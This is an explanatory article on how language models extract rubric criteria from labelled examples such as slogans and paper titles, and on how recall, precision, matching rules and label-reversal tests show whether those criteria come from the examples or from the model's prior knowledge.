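# Extracting quality criteria from examples with language models, and comparing them with expert criteria

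## How a language model is asked for criteria and how its list is scored

Criterion extraction means using a large language model to turn examples of work into a written list of criteria. Each criterion states one property that good items should have or avoid. A rubric is a set of criteria for judging or scoring items. Researchers use extracted rubrics to grade the output of other models, to supply the reward when they train a model, and as instructions for labelling large collections of text. They often check an extracted list by counting how many expert-written criteria for the same task it contains. A high count may mean that the model learned something from the examples, or that it already knew what experts say about the task, and researchers can't tell which from the count alone.

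A company with several hundred advertising slogans, some good and some bad, might want a checklist for judging new ones. In *DSAI*, Cho, Ka and colleagues (2024) took nine slogan criteria from the marketing literature for an experiment with slogans and research-paper titles. According to these criteria, a good slogan is direct, simple without being too simple, pleasant in tone and free of exaggeration. It also conveys the sales idea, looks to the future, positions the brand clearly, stresses what is special about it, and includes its name. Some of these criteria, such as a pleasant tone, leave more room for disagreement than others, such as including the brand name.

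Experts can write such lists, but it takes them a lot of work, which is one reason to ask a model instead. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, a test of how well models answer medical questions. That is nearly ten criteria per dialogue. Because each dialogue has its own rubric, the experts' work grows with the number of examples. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, by Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), gives this difficulty as the main reason for research on generated rubrics.

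The other reason is that experts leave many of their standards unwritten. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mentions a request for a walking tour for elderly people, where a good answer includes rest breaks and accessible routes even though the request mentions neither. An art director who rejects a slogan within seconds may never have put the reason into words, in which case the accepted and rejected slogans are the only record of the standard. Examples are most useful here, because even a model trained on every marketing textbook might not be able to predict which slogans this art director likes.

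### What the model sees

Chen and colleagues distinguish between methods that derive criteria from a task description and methods that derive them from samples. A researcher who uses samples still has to decide which ones to show the model and what to ask about them.

In a positive-only prompt, the researcher shows the model good slogans and asks what they have in common. The answer may include traits that bad slogans also share. If every slogan in the collection is short, for example, "keep it short" is a correct answer but doesn't help separate good from bad. A mixed prompt contains labeled good and bad slogans and asks what distinguishes them. *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026), a study of conversations between businesses, uses a mixed prompt to produce two lists, one of signs that a conversation snippet discusses a given topic and one of signs that it does not. These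 criteria then replace the examples in the classification prompt, which makes it much shorter.

Preference pairs are a more controlled form of the mixed prompt. Each pair holds a "chosen" and a "rejected" response to the same request, so the two differ mainly in quality rather than subject. *SibylSense* (Xu, Potje and colleagues, 2026) includes a full prompt of this kind. The paper uses it as a few-shot baseline, a plain prompt with a handful of examples, and compares a more elaborate method against it. The model received five pairs for medical questions and three for summaries of government reports, where longer texts left less room.

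The prompt casts the model as a rubric designer and gives it a description of the task and the pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The model must first go through all the pairs and look for things the chosen responses consistently do and the rejected ones do not, and for mistakes that recur among the rejected ones. It should prefer criteria that separate most or all of the chosen responses from most or all of the rejected ones. It should leave out anything both sides satisfy, and avoid generic criteria unless the pairs show that they matter. It must then remove details specific to a single request, such as names and figures, and restate each pattern so that it applies to similar tasks. Every item has to be a yes/no question about one thing, with as little overlap between items as possible. The model may write up to 30 items and must give each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.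 It must also explain its list by citing only differences it observed in the pairs.

This prompt asks about as explicitly as possible for criteria drawn from the examples, but nothing in the procedure stops a model from writing criteria it would have produced anyway and then finding support for them in the pairs. Such support is usually easy to find with five pairs and a criterion like "addresses the question directly". The choice of pairs also matters. In the baseline of Xu and colleagues, the chosen response is an expert's reference answer and the rejected one comes from a model, so that model's distinctive writing and formatting habits will recur across the pairs alongside real differences in quality.

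The last kind of prompt contains no examples. The researcher names the task and asks for the features of a good slogan. This no-data baseline is used for comparison, because it gives the list that the model can write from prior knowledge, meaning what it learned about slogans in training.

### Recall, precision and F1

Once the model has written its list, a researcher lays it beside the experts' list and marks the matches. Two fractions summarise the result.

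$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{expert criteria that at least one extracted criterion matches}}{\text{all expert criteria}}$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{extracted criteria that match at least one expert criterion}}{\text{all extracted criteria}}$$

Recall measures how much of the experts' list the model recovered. Precision measures how much of the model's list the experts would recognise. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays low unless both are reasonably high:

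$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose a task has 10 expert criteria. One model writes 12 items, 6 of which each match a different expert criterion. Its recall is 6/10, or 60%, its precision is 6/12, or 50%, and its F1 is 0.55. Another model writes 100 items, 9 of which each match a different criterion. Its recall is 90%, its precision is 9%, and its F1 is 0.16. Ranking by recall alone puts the second list first, although a person using it would have to read through 91 items that match no expert criterion.

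In that example, the 6 matching items on the short list each matched a different expert criterion. If all 6 had restated the same one, precision would still be 50%, but recall would be 10%. Precision is also biased because it is calculated as if the experts' list were complete. Zhang and colleagues call the share of unmatched items (1 minus precision) the "hallucination rate", but an unmatched item may be a sound criterion that the experts left out.

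### Deciding whether two criteria match

Skalnes and colleagues observe that generated criteria are rarely exactly equivalent to expert ones in wording or meaning. Someone therefore has to decide how similar two criteria must be to count as a match. All of these numbers depend on that decision, though it doesn't appear in the formulas.

People can match criteria by hand. Cho and colleagues had one annotator pair up the criteria, using what they call loose matching, and then had three annotators decide on the pairs by majority vote. This works for a short list, but the number of possible pairs grows quickly as lists get longer. In *The Coverage Selection Gap*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) generate pools of several hundred candidate criteria for legal and business reviews, from which a usable rubric has to be selected. Comparing their largest pool of 478 candidates with 58 expert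 criteria gives more than 27,000 possible pairs.

Karkehabadi and colleagues therefore match criteria in two stages. A program first converts each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each expert criterion, it picks the six candidates with the closest embeddings. A language model then decides whether any of those six states the same requirement, about the same thing, and calls for the same action. To measure precision, they search in the other direction, from each candidate to its six nearest expert criteria, and use a separate prompt. They acknowledge that no human checked the model's decisions and that the same model wrote the candidates.

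In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) compare rubrics for moral dilemmas written by philosophers and by models. They found the embedding similarity score too sensitive to sentence structure and word choice. Two criteria above their cut-off can differ in an important detail, and two below it can express the same concern. In criteria for slogans, for example, "include the brand name" and "avoid the brand name" share most of their words but require opposite things. Zhu and Lazar therefore had a model read each candidate pair in context and label it "matched", "nearby" or "none", and they kept both the matched and the nearby pairs.

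Zhang and colleagues apply a stricter rule. The generated item must check the same specific constraint as the expert's and must not be much broader or vaguer. If the expert's item is about Markdown structure (a simple system of text formatting), an item about general quality does not count. In practice, two criteria match if they would accept and reject essentially the same responses. A language model decides which items match. Even with this fairly precise rule, it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time on a sample of 200 items.

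A lenient annotator will probably match "evokes an emotion" with the expert criterion "pleasant tone". They don't match under the strict rule, because a slogan for burglar alarms can evoke fear, which satisfies the first and violates the second. A looser rule can only add matches, so it cannot lower recall. Vague items gain the most matches. Under a loose rule, "has a clear message" could cover four of the nine expert criteria, those on directness, simplicity, the sales idea and positioning.

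When Skalnes and colleagues changed only the definition of a match in the judge's prompt, the F1 of the same rubrics ranged from about 0.5 to 0.1. Two papers may therefore report recalls of 80% and 40% for equally good models because they define a match differently.

Some researchers use graded scores instead of a yes/no decision, but the result still depends on how partial matches are counted. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) computes similarity scores in both directions, then sets a threshold below which an expert criterion counts as missed. In the version that Skalnes and colleagues reproduce, a model rates each pair from 0 to 9, and recall is the average of the best rating for each expert criterion, divided by 9. If every expert criterion has a best rating of 5, recall is 56%, though a judge with a threshold of 7 would find no matches. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida and colleagues,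 2026) rates the whole list from 0 to 10 for recall and for precision, without pairing individual items.

### How much length alone can do

Loose matching and long lists reinforce each other. Suppose that a generic piece of advice about slogans has a 5% chance of loosely matching any given expert criterion, by luck and vagueness alone. The chance that at least one of $n$ such items matches it is

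$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^n$$

if the items are independent. For 18 items this comes to about 60%, and for 100 items to about 99%. These lengths are realistic: Cho and colleagues print a list of 18 items that a model wrote after seeing good slogans, and one of 100 that it wrote after seeing none.

Since the same chance applies to every expert criterion, the expected recall of a list of generic items is also 60% for 18 items and 99% for 100. Expected precision is no lower for the longer list, because with 10 expert criteria, each generic item has a 40% chance of matching at least one, regardless of the list's length. F1, calculated from these averages, rises from 0.48 to 0.57. A stricter matching rule helps considerably, but length alone still produces a wide gap in recall. If the chance of an accidental match is 1%, expected recall is 17% for 18 items and 63% for 100.

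The figures illustrate the size of the problem but do not estimate it for any actual list, because real items are not independent. A model that writes 100 pieces of advice repeats itself, and some expert criteria attract far more accidental matches than others ("be direct" more than "include the brand name"). With an embedding shortlist, the judge reads only six candidates for each criterion, but the six nearest of 478 will usually be closer to the criterion than the six nearest of 18, so a longer list still has an advantage. Comparing lists of equal length is a straightforward precaution.

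### Examples or prior knowledge

Even with equal lengths and a strict rule, recall may be high because the model found the criteria in the examples or because it already knew them, perhaps from the same marketing articles that the experts used. A criterion is grounded if it is on the list because of the examples and would change if they changed. A researcher can test this by changing only the examples, either removing them or reversing their labels. Labels can be reversed by presenting bad slogans as good or by swapping the two labels in a mixed prompt.

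| Change | Prediction if the criteria come from the examples | Prediction if they come from prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the examples | Recall falls | Recall stays about the same |
| Present bad slogans as good in a positive-only prompt | The list describes the bad slogans | The list still describes good slogans |
| Swap the labels in a mixed prompt | The criteria turn into their opposites | The criteria barely change |

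If recall does not fall when the examples are removed, the model did not need them to reach that score, but it may still have used them when it had them, for instance to choose among criteria it already knew. An item-by-item comparison of the lists produced with and without examples helps, because lists with equal recall can contain quite different criteria. Swapping the labels on the good and bad examples should reverse only the criteria on which the two groups differ. If good and bad slogans name the brand equally often, the swap gives a model no reason to recommend leaving the name out.

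A model may also read a clumsy slogan labeled "good", treat the label as a mistake, and base its answer on prior knowledge about slogans. A company whose taste differs from marketing textbooks still gets the textbook checklist, so it makes little practical difference to the company whether the model ignored the examples or overrode their labels.

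## Slogans and paper titles with examples, with reversed labels and with no examples

Using the same collections of slogans and research-paper titles, Cho and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt, presented bad examples as good, and swapped the labels in a prompt with both good and bad examples. They used GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. They concluded that GPT-4o took its criteria mainly from prior knowledge and much less from the texts in the prompt. Their results support much of this conclusion, and the results with reversed labels are more informative about it than the high recall without examples.

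### How GPT-4o sorted the texts into good and bad

The slogans come from a public dataset in which most of the companies are little known, so a brand's fame is unlikely to affect judgements of its slogan. One example is "Your Brand Destination For Swimwear", from the swimwear shop Bikini Village. Others, such as "SEO & Web Analytics Company Ahmedabad, India", read more like web page titles. The research titles average nine words and come from an existing collection of 10,874 titles and abstracts.

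For each kind of text, the researchers condensed two published guides into one set of criteria. The nine slogan criteria draw on marketing papers from 2007 and 2017, and the twelve title criteria draw on papers from 2016 and 2019. According to the title criteria, a good title has a simple format and is direct, specific, concise and neither too long nor too short. It contains the essential scientific keywords, puts the important terms first and states the paper's main theme. It avoids jargon and whimsical words, and it mentions the place of the study and the sample size only if they add scientific value. It describes the paper's subject instead of stating a result or asking a question.

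The nine criteria omit some of the advice in the guides they were condensed from. For example, the 2017 marketing paper names memorability as a quality of good slogans, but none of the nine criteria mentions it. If a model's output includes the criterion that slogans should be memorable, that criterion matches expert advice but has no obvious match among the nine.

To obtain good and bad examples, the researchers annotated 10 to 20 texts of each kind (slogans and paper titles) by hand and adjusted a prompt to bring GPT-4o's answers as close as possible to theirs. GPT-4o then annotated 3,000 texts of each kind, judging whether each text met each criterion. A text's score was the number of criteria it met. For each kind, the researchers used the 600 highest-scoring texts as good examples and the 600 lowest-scoring as bad examples, leaving out the 1,800 in between. The annotation cost about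 $3.50 per 3,000 annotations.

No art director or journal editor judged these texts as a whole. A slogan counts as good here if GPT-4o found that it met many of the nine criteria, and Cho and colleagues themselves note that the labels stand for the presence of particular features and not for overall quality. They also published how often each set met each criterion, shown here with the widest gaps first:

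| Slogan criterion | Good set | Bad set |
|---|---|---|
| Simple without being too simple | 100% | 0% |
| Stresses what is special about the brand | 99% | 0% |
| Conveys the sales idea | 98% | 4% |
| Positions the brand clearly | 93% | 2% |
| Pleasant tone | 84% | 1% |
| Looks to the future | 81% | 1% |
| Includes the brand name | 99% | 30% |
| Direct | 99% | 61% |
| Free of exaggeration | 99% | 91% |

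Six of the nine criteria separate the good slogans from the bad ones almost perfectly. The rule against exaggeration hardly separates them, because nearly all the bad slogans follow it too.

The criteria separated good titles from bad ones even more sharply. Each of the twelve criteria applied to 100% of the good titles, rounded to the nearest percent. Seven of them, including directness, conciseness and stating the main theme, each applied to 3% of the bad titles or fewer. Only three were common among the bad titles: following the rule on place and sample size (72%), avoiding whimsical words (60%) and avoiding jargon (44%).

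### What GPT-4o saw in each prompt

In the positive-only prompt, the researchers gave GPT-4o all 600 good texts and asked for the characteristics of high-quality texts. In the mixed prompt, they gave it all 1,200 texts with their labels. They told it to base its criteria on the texts provided.

They then repeated both prompts with reversed labels. In the reversed positive-only prompt, GPT-4o saw the 600 bad texts labeled as good. In the reversed mixed prompt, it saw all 1,200 texts with the labels swapped. They also ran the no-data baseline. In the last prompt, GPT-4o saw the two groups without labels and wasn't told that the task was about quality.

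The following table gives recall of the expert criteria. The percentages are from the paper, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them, out of 9 and 12.

| Prompt | Slogans | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| No data | 88.9% (8) | 83.3% (10) |
| Positive-only | 66.7% (6) | 54.2% (6.5) |
| Mixed | 50.0% (4.5) | 75.0% (9) |
| Reversed positive-only | 94.4% (8.5) | 45.8% (5.5) |
| Reversed mixed | 77.8% (7) | 83.3% (10) |

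The scores of 50.0% and 94.4% can't come from counting only whole matches out of nine, which would give multiples of 11.1%. Half credit for partial matches would explain both scores, as well as the two unusual percentages for titles. This is an inference from the percentages, but it is the simplest explanation that fits them.

One criterion is worth 11 percentage points for slogans and 8 for titles, so small differences in the table mean very little. If GPT-4o had matched all nine slogan criteria with reversed labels and six with the correct ones, the two lists would differ on three criteria, all in the same direction. Chance could easily explain that difference, since three coin tosses all land the same way one time in four. The table also gives only one figure per prompt, with no range over repeated runs, although a language model usually writes a somewhat different list each time.

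### Recall without examples

GPT-4o recovered 8 of the 9 slogan criteria and 10 of the 12 title criteria without seeing any examples. These matches must have come from prior knowledge or from loose matching. Without this baseline, a researcher who got 89% recall with examples might easily have credited the examples.

When GPT-4o did have examples, it is harder to tell what they contributed. For slogans, recall fell from 8 criteria with no examples to 6 with good examples and 4.5 with both good and bad ones. This drop doesn't show that the examples made the lists worse, because the list made without examples has 100 items and the other two have 18 and 17, and a difference in length can by itself produce a drop this large.

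The drop therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o got worse at the task when it had examples, or that the examples were useless. A researcher could settle part of this with little work by asking for 18 criteria without examples, or by drawing 18 at random from the 100 many times and averaging the recall. If 18 no-data criteria also matched about six expert criteria, the examples would have made no difference to recall, but if they matched three, the examples would have helped a great deal. The published table is consistent with either result.

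Slogans and titles may also be easy for a model without examples, because so much general advice about them is in print. In medicine, results are less favourable. According to *RubricRAG*, rubrics that models wrote for HealthBench questions without examples were safe and broadly right, but often more generic than the physicians' own.

### Recall with reversed labels

List length is much less of a problem when comparing correct and reversed labels, because GPT-4o saw examples in both cases and did not write 100 items. Recall of the expert criteria rose when the labels were reversed, though it should have fallen sharply if GPT-4o had taken its criteria from the texts. Of the 21 criteria for slogans and titles together, GPT-4o matched 12.5 with the positive-only prompt and 14 with its reversed version. It matched 13.5 with the mixed prompt and 17 with its reversed version.

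The rises may be due to chance, but the important result is that recall stayed high. The clearest case is the reversed positive-only prompt for slogans, where GPT-4o saw 600 slogans and matched 8.5 of the 9 expert criteria. Six of those criteria applied to no more than 4% of the slogans in the prompt. Since GPT-4o missed only half a criterion, it must have received credit for at least 5.5 of these six. It recommended qualities such as a pleasant tone or an orientation to the future, though by its own earlier judgement almost none of the 600 slogans had either. If that judgement was right, these criteria can't have come from the examples.

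GPT-4o's labels may not have been entirely right. By these labels, practically none of the 600 bad paper titles states the main theme of its paper or is informative and specific. That is hard to believe, because even a clumsy title of a published paper usually says what the paper is about. When GPT-4o marked a title down on one criterion, it may have tended to mark it down on the others as well, as human graders often do. If so, more of the bad titles have the good traits than were labeled as having them, and a model could correctly extract "state the main theme" from them. The two sets would still differ, but by less than the difference in percentages, and reversing the labels would be a weaker test than it appears.

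The mixed prompt provides separate evidence that GPT-4o made little use of the texts. In the version with correct labels, GPT-4o was given 600 good and 600 bad slogans and asked to find what distinguished them. Six of the nine expert criteria separated the two groups almost perfectly when GPT-4o judged one slogan at a time. With the mixed prompt, it matched only 4.5 of the nine, so it missed at least 1.5 of those six. A careful reader comparing the two groups would be unlikely to miss a trait that 99% of one group has and 0% of the other.

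The evidence from the reversed titles is more mixed. GPT-4o matched 5.5 of the 12 criteria, down from 6.5 with the good titles. Many of the bad titles meet three of the criteria, so at least 2.5 of the matches were for traits that the bad titles rarely have. But recall was also low with correct labels, even though every good title met every criterion. The title lists mostly show that GPT-4o mentioned few of the experts' points with either set.

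### Overlap between the lists

Cho and colleagues also compared the extracted lists with one another, and they rest much of their argument on these overlaps:

| Lists compared | Slogans | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Positive-only and reversed positive-only | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Mixed and reversed mixed | 81.8% | 89.5% |
| No data and positive-only | 100.0% | 95.6% |
| No data and mixed | 100.0% | 92.3% |
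| No data and reversed positive-only | 90.0% | 94.1% |
| No data and reversed mixed | 96.4% | 85.2% |

An overlap percentage depends on which list is the denominator. In the no-data comparisons, the percentages indicate that it is the list extracted from examples, not the 100 criteria that GPT-4o wrote with no data. An overlap of 96.4% cannot be a share of 100 items, even with half credit, but it equals 27 out of 28. For titles, the positive-only list has 23 items and the mixed list has 13, which fits the overlaps of 95.65% (22 of 23) and 92.3% (12 of 13). So the 100% for positive-only slogans almost certainly means that all 18 criteria extracted from good slogans had a loose match among GPT-4o's 100.

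This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a hundred pieces of advice about slogans cover most of what anyone would recommend. Even if GPT-4o had drawn its list faithfully from the examples, nearly every item might have a match among them. The share of the 100 that match one of the 18 items would be a better measure of how similar the two lists are, but 18 items could hardly cover 100 different ones. Another useful comparison would be a list written by a person who had studied the slogans but read no marketing advice. If 90% of that person's items were among the 100, an overlap of 100% would mean little.

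The overlap between the positive-only list and its reversed version is more informative, because both lists are much shorter. The researchers found nearly 90% of the slogan criteria in common, although one list came from the best 600 slogans and the other from the worst. Good and bad slogans may share traits such as brevity, but this can't explain most of the overlap. Half of the 18 criteria from the good slogans describe traits that are at least about three times as common in the good set as in the bad set, and most of these criteria must also have appeared on the list from the bad slogans.

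Still, an overlap of 89.5% is hard to reconcile with the recall figures. If the two slogan lists contain nearly the same criteria, they should match nearly the same expert criteria, but one matches 6 and the other 8.5. A few new items could account for the difference, but loose matching is at least as likely an explanation. "Use an upbeat message" might be matched with "inspire the audience", and "inspire the audience" with the experts' "future-oriented", though nobody would match "use an upbeat message" with "future-oriented". Cho and colleagues write that reversing the labels produced minimal changes, which is true of the overlaps but not of recall, which changed by more than a quarter of the slogan criteria in their table.

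### Signs that GPT-4o did read the texts

When bad titles were labelled as good, GPT-4o extracted criteria that favoured figurative language and arousing the reader's curiosity. The experts give the opposite advice, to "avoid whimsical or amusing words". Forty percent of the bad titles broke this rule and none of the good ones did. Arousing curiosity is common advice for headlines, so GPT-4o could also have drawn that criterion from prior knowledge. Advice to use figurative language in research paper titles is less common, so that criterion more likely came from the whimsical titles in the prompt.

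The overlaps with the no-data list suggest the same thing. For both slogans and titles, with both positive-only and mixed prompts, the reversed-label list overlapped less with the no-data list than the correct-label list did. The largest drops were from 100% to 90% for positive-only slogans and from 92.3% to 85.2% for mixed titles. These differences amount to only a few items and could be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if the reversed labels moved some criteria away from the textbook advice.

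So GPT-4o probably did not ignore the examples altogether. It wrote a mostly conventional list and added or changed a few items to fit the examples. For someone who wants to know an unusual art director's taste, these items would be the valuable part of the list. They do not raise recall, and a score based on the experts' criteria counts those about figurative language as errors.

### Why the labels make the test circular

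GPT-4o labelled the texts by the expert criteria. The researchers then asked it what the labelled texts had in common and counted the expert criteria in its answer. The advantage of this method is that the right answer is known, because the expert criteria are planted criteria, meaning rules that an experimenter used to create the labels. With human ratings, a criterion missing from the answer might have played no part in the ratings, whereas here each criterion added to the score.

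GPT-4o could have guessed the planted criteria, so with correct labels, a model that studied the texts closely and one that never looked at them would both write down the textbook advice. A planted rule that no one would guess, such as that good slogans have an even number of words, would distinguish the two models, because a model could only get it from the data.

GPT-4o both labelled the slogans and looked for what the good ones share, which should make the task easier than it would be with human labels. Terms such as "pleasant" and "clear positioning" leave room for interpretation, and the labels record GPT-4o's interpretation, so the model is looking for a pattern in its own judgements. Human raters would disagree with GPT-4o on some slogans and with each other on others, which would make the pattern weaker. Unusually difficult data therefore doesn't explain GPT-4o's modest recall with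 correct labels, between 50% and 75%.

The circularity does not undermine the reversal result in the same way. When labels follow the expert criteria closely, a reversal should be easy to detect, because hardly any slogan in the "good" set then has a pleasant tone. GPT-4o either did not detect the reversal or gave more weight to the textbook criteria than to the examples.

### Discriminative power

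Recall depends on what the experts wrote. Cho and colleagues used a second measure that depends only on the labelled texts. A criterion's discriminative power is the share of the texts meeting it that belong to the good set:

$$\text{DP} = P(\text{good} \mid \text{the text meets the criterion})$$

If 240 of the 300 slogans that promise quality are good, the criterion "promise quality" has a discriminative power of 0.8. For a criterion about something to avoid, discriminative power is the share of bad texts among those that break it. Because the good and bad sets are equally large, a trait unrelated to the labels scores about 0.5. The researchers regard scores up to 0.5 as a failure, those between 0.5 and 0.6 as too generic, and those over 0.6 as strong.

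They had a model check every criterion from the positive-only and mixed lists, with correct labels, against the texts. The counts and medians here come from their table of individual scores:

| List | Criteria scored | Under 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.6 | Over 0.6 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogans, positive-only | 18 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 0.76 |
| Slogans, mixed | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 0.62 |
| Titles, positive-only | 23 | 3 | 3 | 17 | 0.65 |
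| Titles, mixed | 12 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 0.67 |

For titles, the paper's text counts fewer weak criteria than this, but the individual scores are the better guide.

Four of the 70 criteria score under 0.5, which means that GPT-4o listed them as marks of good texts but they were more common in bad ones. The lowest-scoring one, a criterion for titles, scores 0.34, so about two thirds of the titles that met it were bad. All four come from positive-only prompts, which gave GPT-4o no bad texts to compare with. A mixed prompt should prevent this error. However, if the four were distributed at random among the 70 criteria, all of them would be on the positive-only lists about 11% of the time.

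The mixed prompt did not make the slogan criteria more useful overall. Nearly half of its 17 criteria are in the generic band, compared with 2 of the 18 from good slogans alone. Surprisingly, GPT-4o did worse at finding differences when it could see both groups. The size of the prompt may be one reason. Finding out whether a trait is more common in one group requires something like a running count over 1,200 slogans, and nothing in the prompt makes the model keep one.

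A low score doesn't mean that an expert would object to the criterion. A rule that almost everyone follows may be sound and still help little in telling these good and bad texts apart. For example, 99% of good slogans and 91% of bad ones are free of exaggeration, so the expert criterion "no exaggeration" has a discriminative power of 0.52, calculated the same way. It would count as too generic, although it is one of the nine rules behind the labels. The rule on place and sample size in titles scores 0.58.

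Discriminative power measures whether a criterion is true of the data, so a high score doesn't show that the criterion came from the examples. Six of the nine expert criteria for slogans score over 0.95, though the marketing scholars who wrote them hadn't seen this dataset. GPT-4o could have written down a rule it already knew, and the rule would score well because GPT-4o had used much the same rules to sort the slogans. If the no-data list, which GPT-4o wrote without seeing any texts, also had a median of 0.76, the good slogans would have added nothing that this measure can detect. However, the published scores cover only the lists that GPT-4o wrote with examples.

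The measure can also be skewed because Cho and colleagues leave out texts to which a criterion doesn't apply, such as slogans without technical terms when the criterion is about technical terms. This can leave unequal numbers of good and bad texts. If a criterion applies to 300 good slogans and 100 bad ones, a trait unrelated to quality would score 0.75 and look strong, because the score would reflect which texts mention the subject rather than how well they handle it.

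### Hiding the task

If prior knowledge about slogans gets in the way, the prompt can omit that the task is about good slogans. Cho and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4o two unlabelled groups of texts without mentioning quality. It answered with vague, generic descriptions. They took this to mean that hiding the task is not enough and that the model needs a more structured procedure, so they built one that keeps the task hidden but has the model describe texts one at a time.

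However, the prompt changed two things at once. It did not tell GPT-4o that the texts differed in quality, or which group was which. A prompt that labeled the groups "A" and "B" and asked for the ten clearest differences would have hidden the task but still directed the model to compare the groups. The result also shows that prior knowledge is useful as well as a source of bias. Two groups of 600 slogans differ in many ways, such as industry and punctuation, and a reader needs some idea of what matters to choose which differences to report.

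### Later models

No one appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with a model from 2025 or 2026. GPT-4o is more than two years old, and newer models are far better at analysing long inputs. They might detect and report that the labels are reversed, which a count of matched criteria would not record. They also contain more information about what experts recommend, so their recall without examples is unlikely to be lower than GPT-4o's.

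Work on other tasks suggests that models often give weight to both the prompt and their prior knowledge. Cho and colleagues cite *ClashEval* (2024), by Wu, Wu and Zou, in which advanced models went against the information in the prompt in about 40% of predictions where the two conflicted, and followed it in the majority.

*Variable names provide priors* (2026) measures the same conflict for numerical predictions. The models received a few worked examples and predicted a number from several named quantities. In some trials, the examples contradicted the relation the names suggested. With the names removed, predictions followed the examples in either direction. The score for the predicted relation reached +0.861 after five examples that supported the expected relation and −0.858 after five that contradicted it. With the names in place, five contradicting examples moved the score only to −0.24,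 a level reached after about 2.4 examples without the names.

In the study, prior knowledge accounted for an estimated 0.43 of the prediction (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.51). Across the 12 tasks, this share ranged from 0.17 for calculating bending moments to 1.00 for the shear strength of soil, where the predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

Hiding the names when models predicted numbers worked far better than hiding the task did with slogans. Predicting a number is a much narrower task than writing a list of criteria, and it was still clear exactly what the model had to predict. But a result from slogans may not apply to other subjects, since the same models relied almost entirely on the examples in one task and not at all in another.

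## Five classification tasks with and without examples

Cho and colleagues scored GPT-4o's criteria by how closely they resembled an expert list. For someone who wants to use the criteria, it matters more whether they sort new items correctly. Liu, Yu and He (2024), in *On the Role of Model Prior in Real-World Inductive Reasoning*, tested this on five classification tasks and found that criteria written without examples worked about as well as criteria written with them. Examples made a clear difference when other researchers planted criteria that a model can't easily guess.

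In each of the five tasks, a model (GPT-4o in most experiments) wrote criteria for recognising one class of items. Three tasks used text, and their classes were: comments that make an online conversation unhealthy, funny posts from a Reddit joke forum, and hotel reviews by real guests, as opposed to invented ones. The fourth task was to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays. The fifth used images paired with questions, and the task was to predict when GPT-4o would hallucinate, for instance by claiming to see an object that isn't there. Half of the items in each task belonged to the class, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

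### Three ways of writing the criteria

In direct prompting, GPT-4o receives a task description and 30 labelled examples, and writes five criteria. In the version without examples, it receives a similar description and the same request.

Iterative refinement starts from those five criteria. The researchers measure how accurately each one sorts a validation set of 100 to 400 other labelled items. They then give GPT-4o the 30 examples and the five best criteria, ranked and with their accuracies, and ask for better criteria. After three rounds, they keep the five most accurate. In the version without examples, GPT-4o sees only the ranked criteria and their accuracies.

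The third method, HypoGeniC, from *Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024), uses wrong predictions to find new criteria. The model writes a first set of criteria from a few examples, and a program then goes through the remaining labelled examples one at a time. For each example, the model makes a separate prediction with each of the highest-scoring criteria, and the program updates their scores. If too many of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a pool. When the pool is full, the model writes new criteria to cover the examples in it, and only the highest-scoring criteria, old or new, stay on the list.

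The score of criterion $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{\text{correct predictions with } i}{n_i} + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_i}}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of examples on which the program has tested the criterion, $t$ is the number of examples processed so far, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is accuracy, and the second is a bonus for criteria with few tests. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, as in the experiments of Liu, Yu and He, and the program has processed 50 examples. A criterion that was right in 70% of 40 tests scores 0.70 + 0.16 = 0.86. One that was right in 60% of 5 tests scores 0.60 + 0.44 = 1.04, so it ranks higher for now and gets more tests. Without the bonus, a good criterion could drop off the list after a few unlucky predictions.

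In the version of HypoGeniC without examples, GPT-4o received the criteria ranked by score and never saw the items that they got wrong.

### Accuracy on new items

To test a criterion, GPT-4o read it together with a new item and decided whether the item belonged to the class. The table gives the accuracy in percent, averaged over the five tasks:

| Method | Best criterion, no examples | Best criterion, examples | Average of five, no examples | Average of five, examples |
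|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 68.62 | 68.56 | 62.12 | 62.72 |
| Iterative refinement | 70.38 | 70.20 | 66.76 | 66.68 |
| HypoGeniC | 68.66 | 67.18 | 63.76 | 63.04 |

The best criterion was more accurate with examples in 6 of the 15 combinations of task and method, and without examples in the other 9. The largest gap was for hotel reviews with HypoGeniC, where examples lowered accuracy from 69.2% to 62.4%, but the accuracy with examples varied widely over the three runs. Two other models gave similar results with direct prompting. The best criteria from Qwen2-VL-72B averaged 65.0% without examples and 63.8% with them, and those from Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 64.4% and 64.1%.

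Measuring accuracy avoids the problems of matching and list length, since every list has five items. But when GPT-4o decides whether a review is genuine, it can draw on its own ideas about fake reviews regardless of the criterion in the prompt, which would make good and bad criteria look alike.

Liu, Yu and He checked for this by leaving the task, such as detecting pneumonia or fake reviews, out of the test prompt and asking GPT-4o only whether the item fitted the pattern. The best criteria averaged 66.9% without examples and 66.0% with them. Results on individual tasks differed more. Examples raised the accuracy of the best criterion for X-rays from 75.6% to 80.8%, and lowered it for hallucinations from 63.1% to 57.5%. Some of this is probably chance, since each test set has only a few hundred items, but examples may well help in one task and hurt in another with little change in the average.

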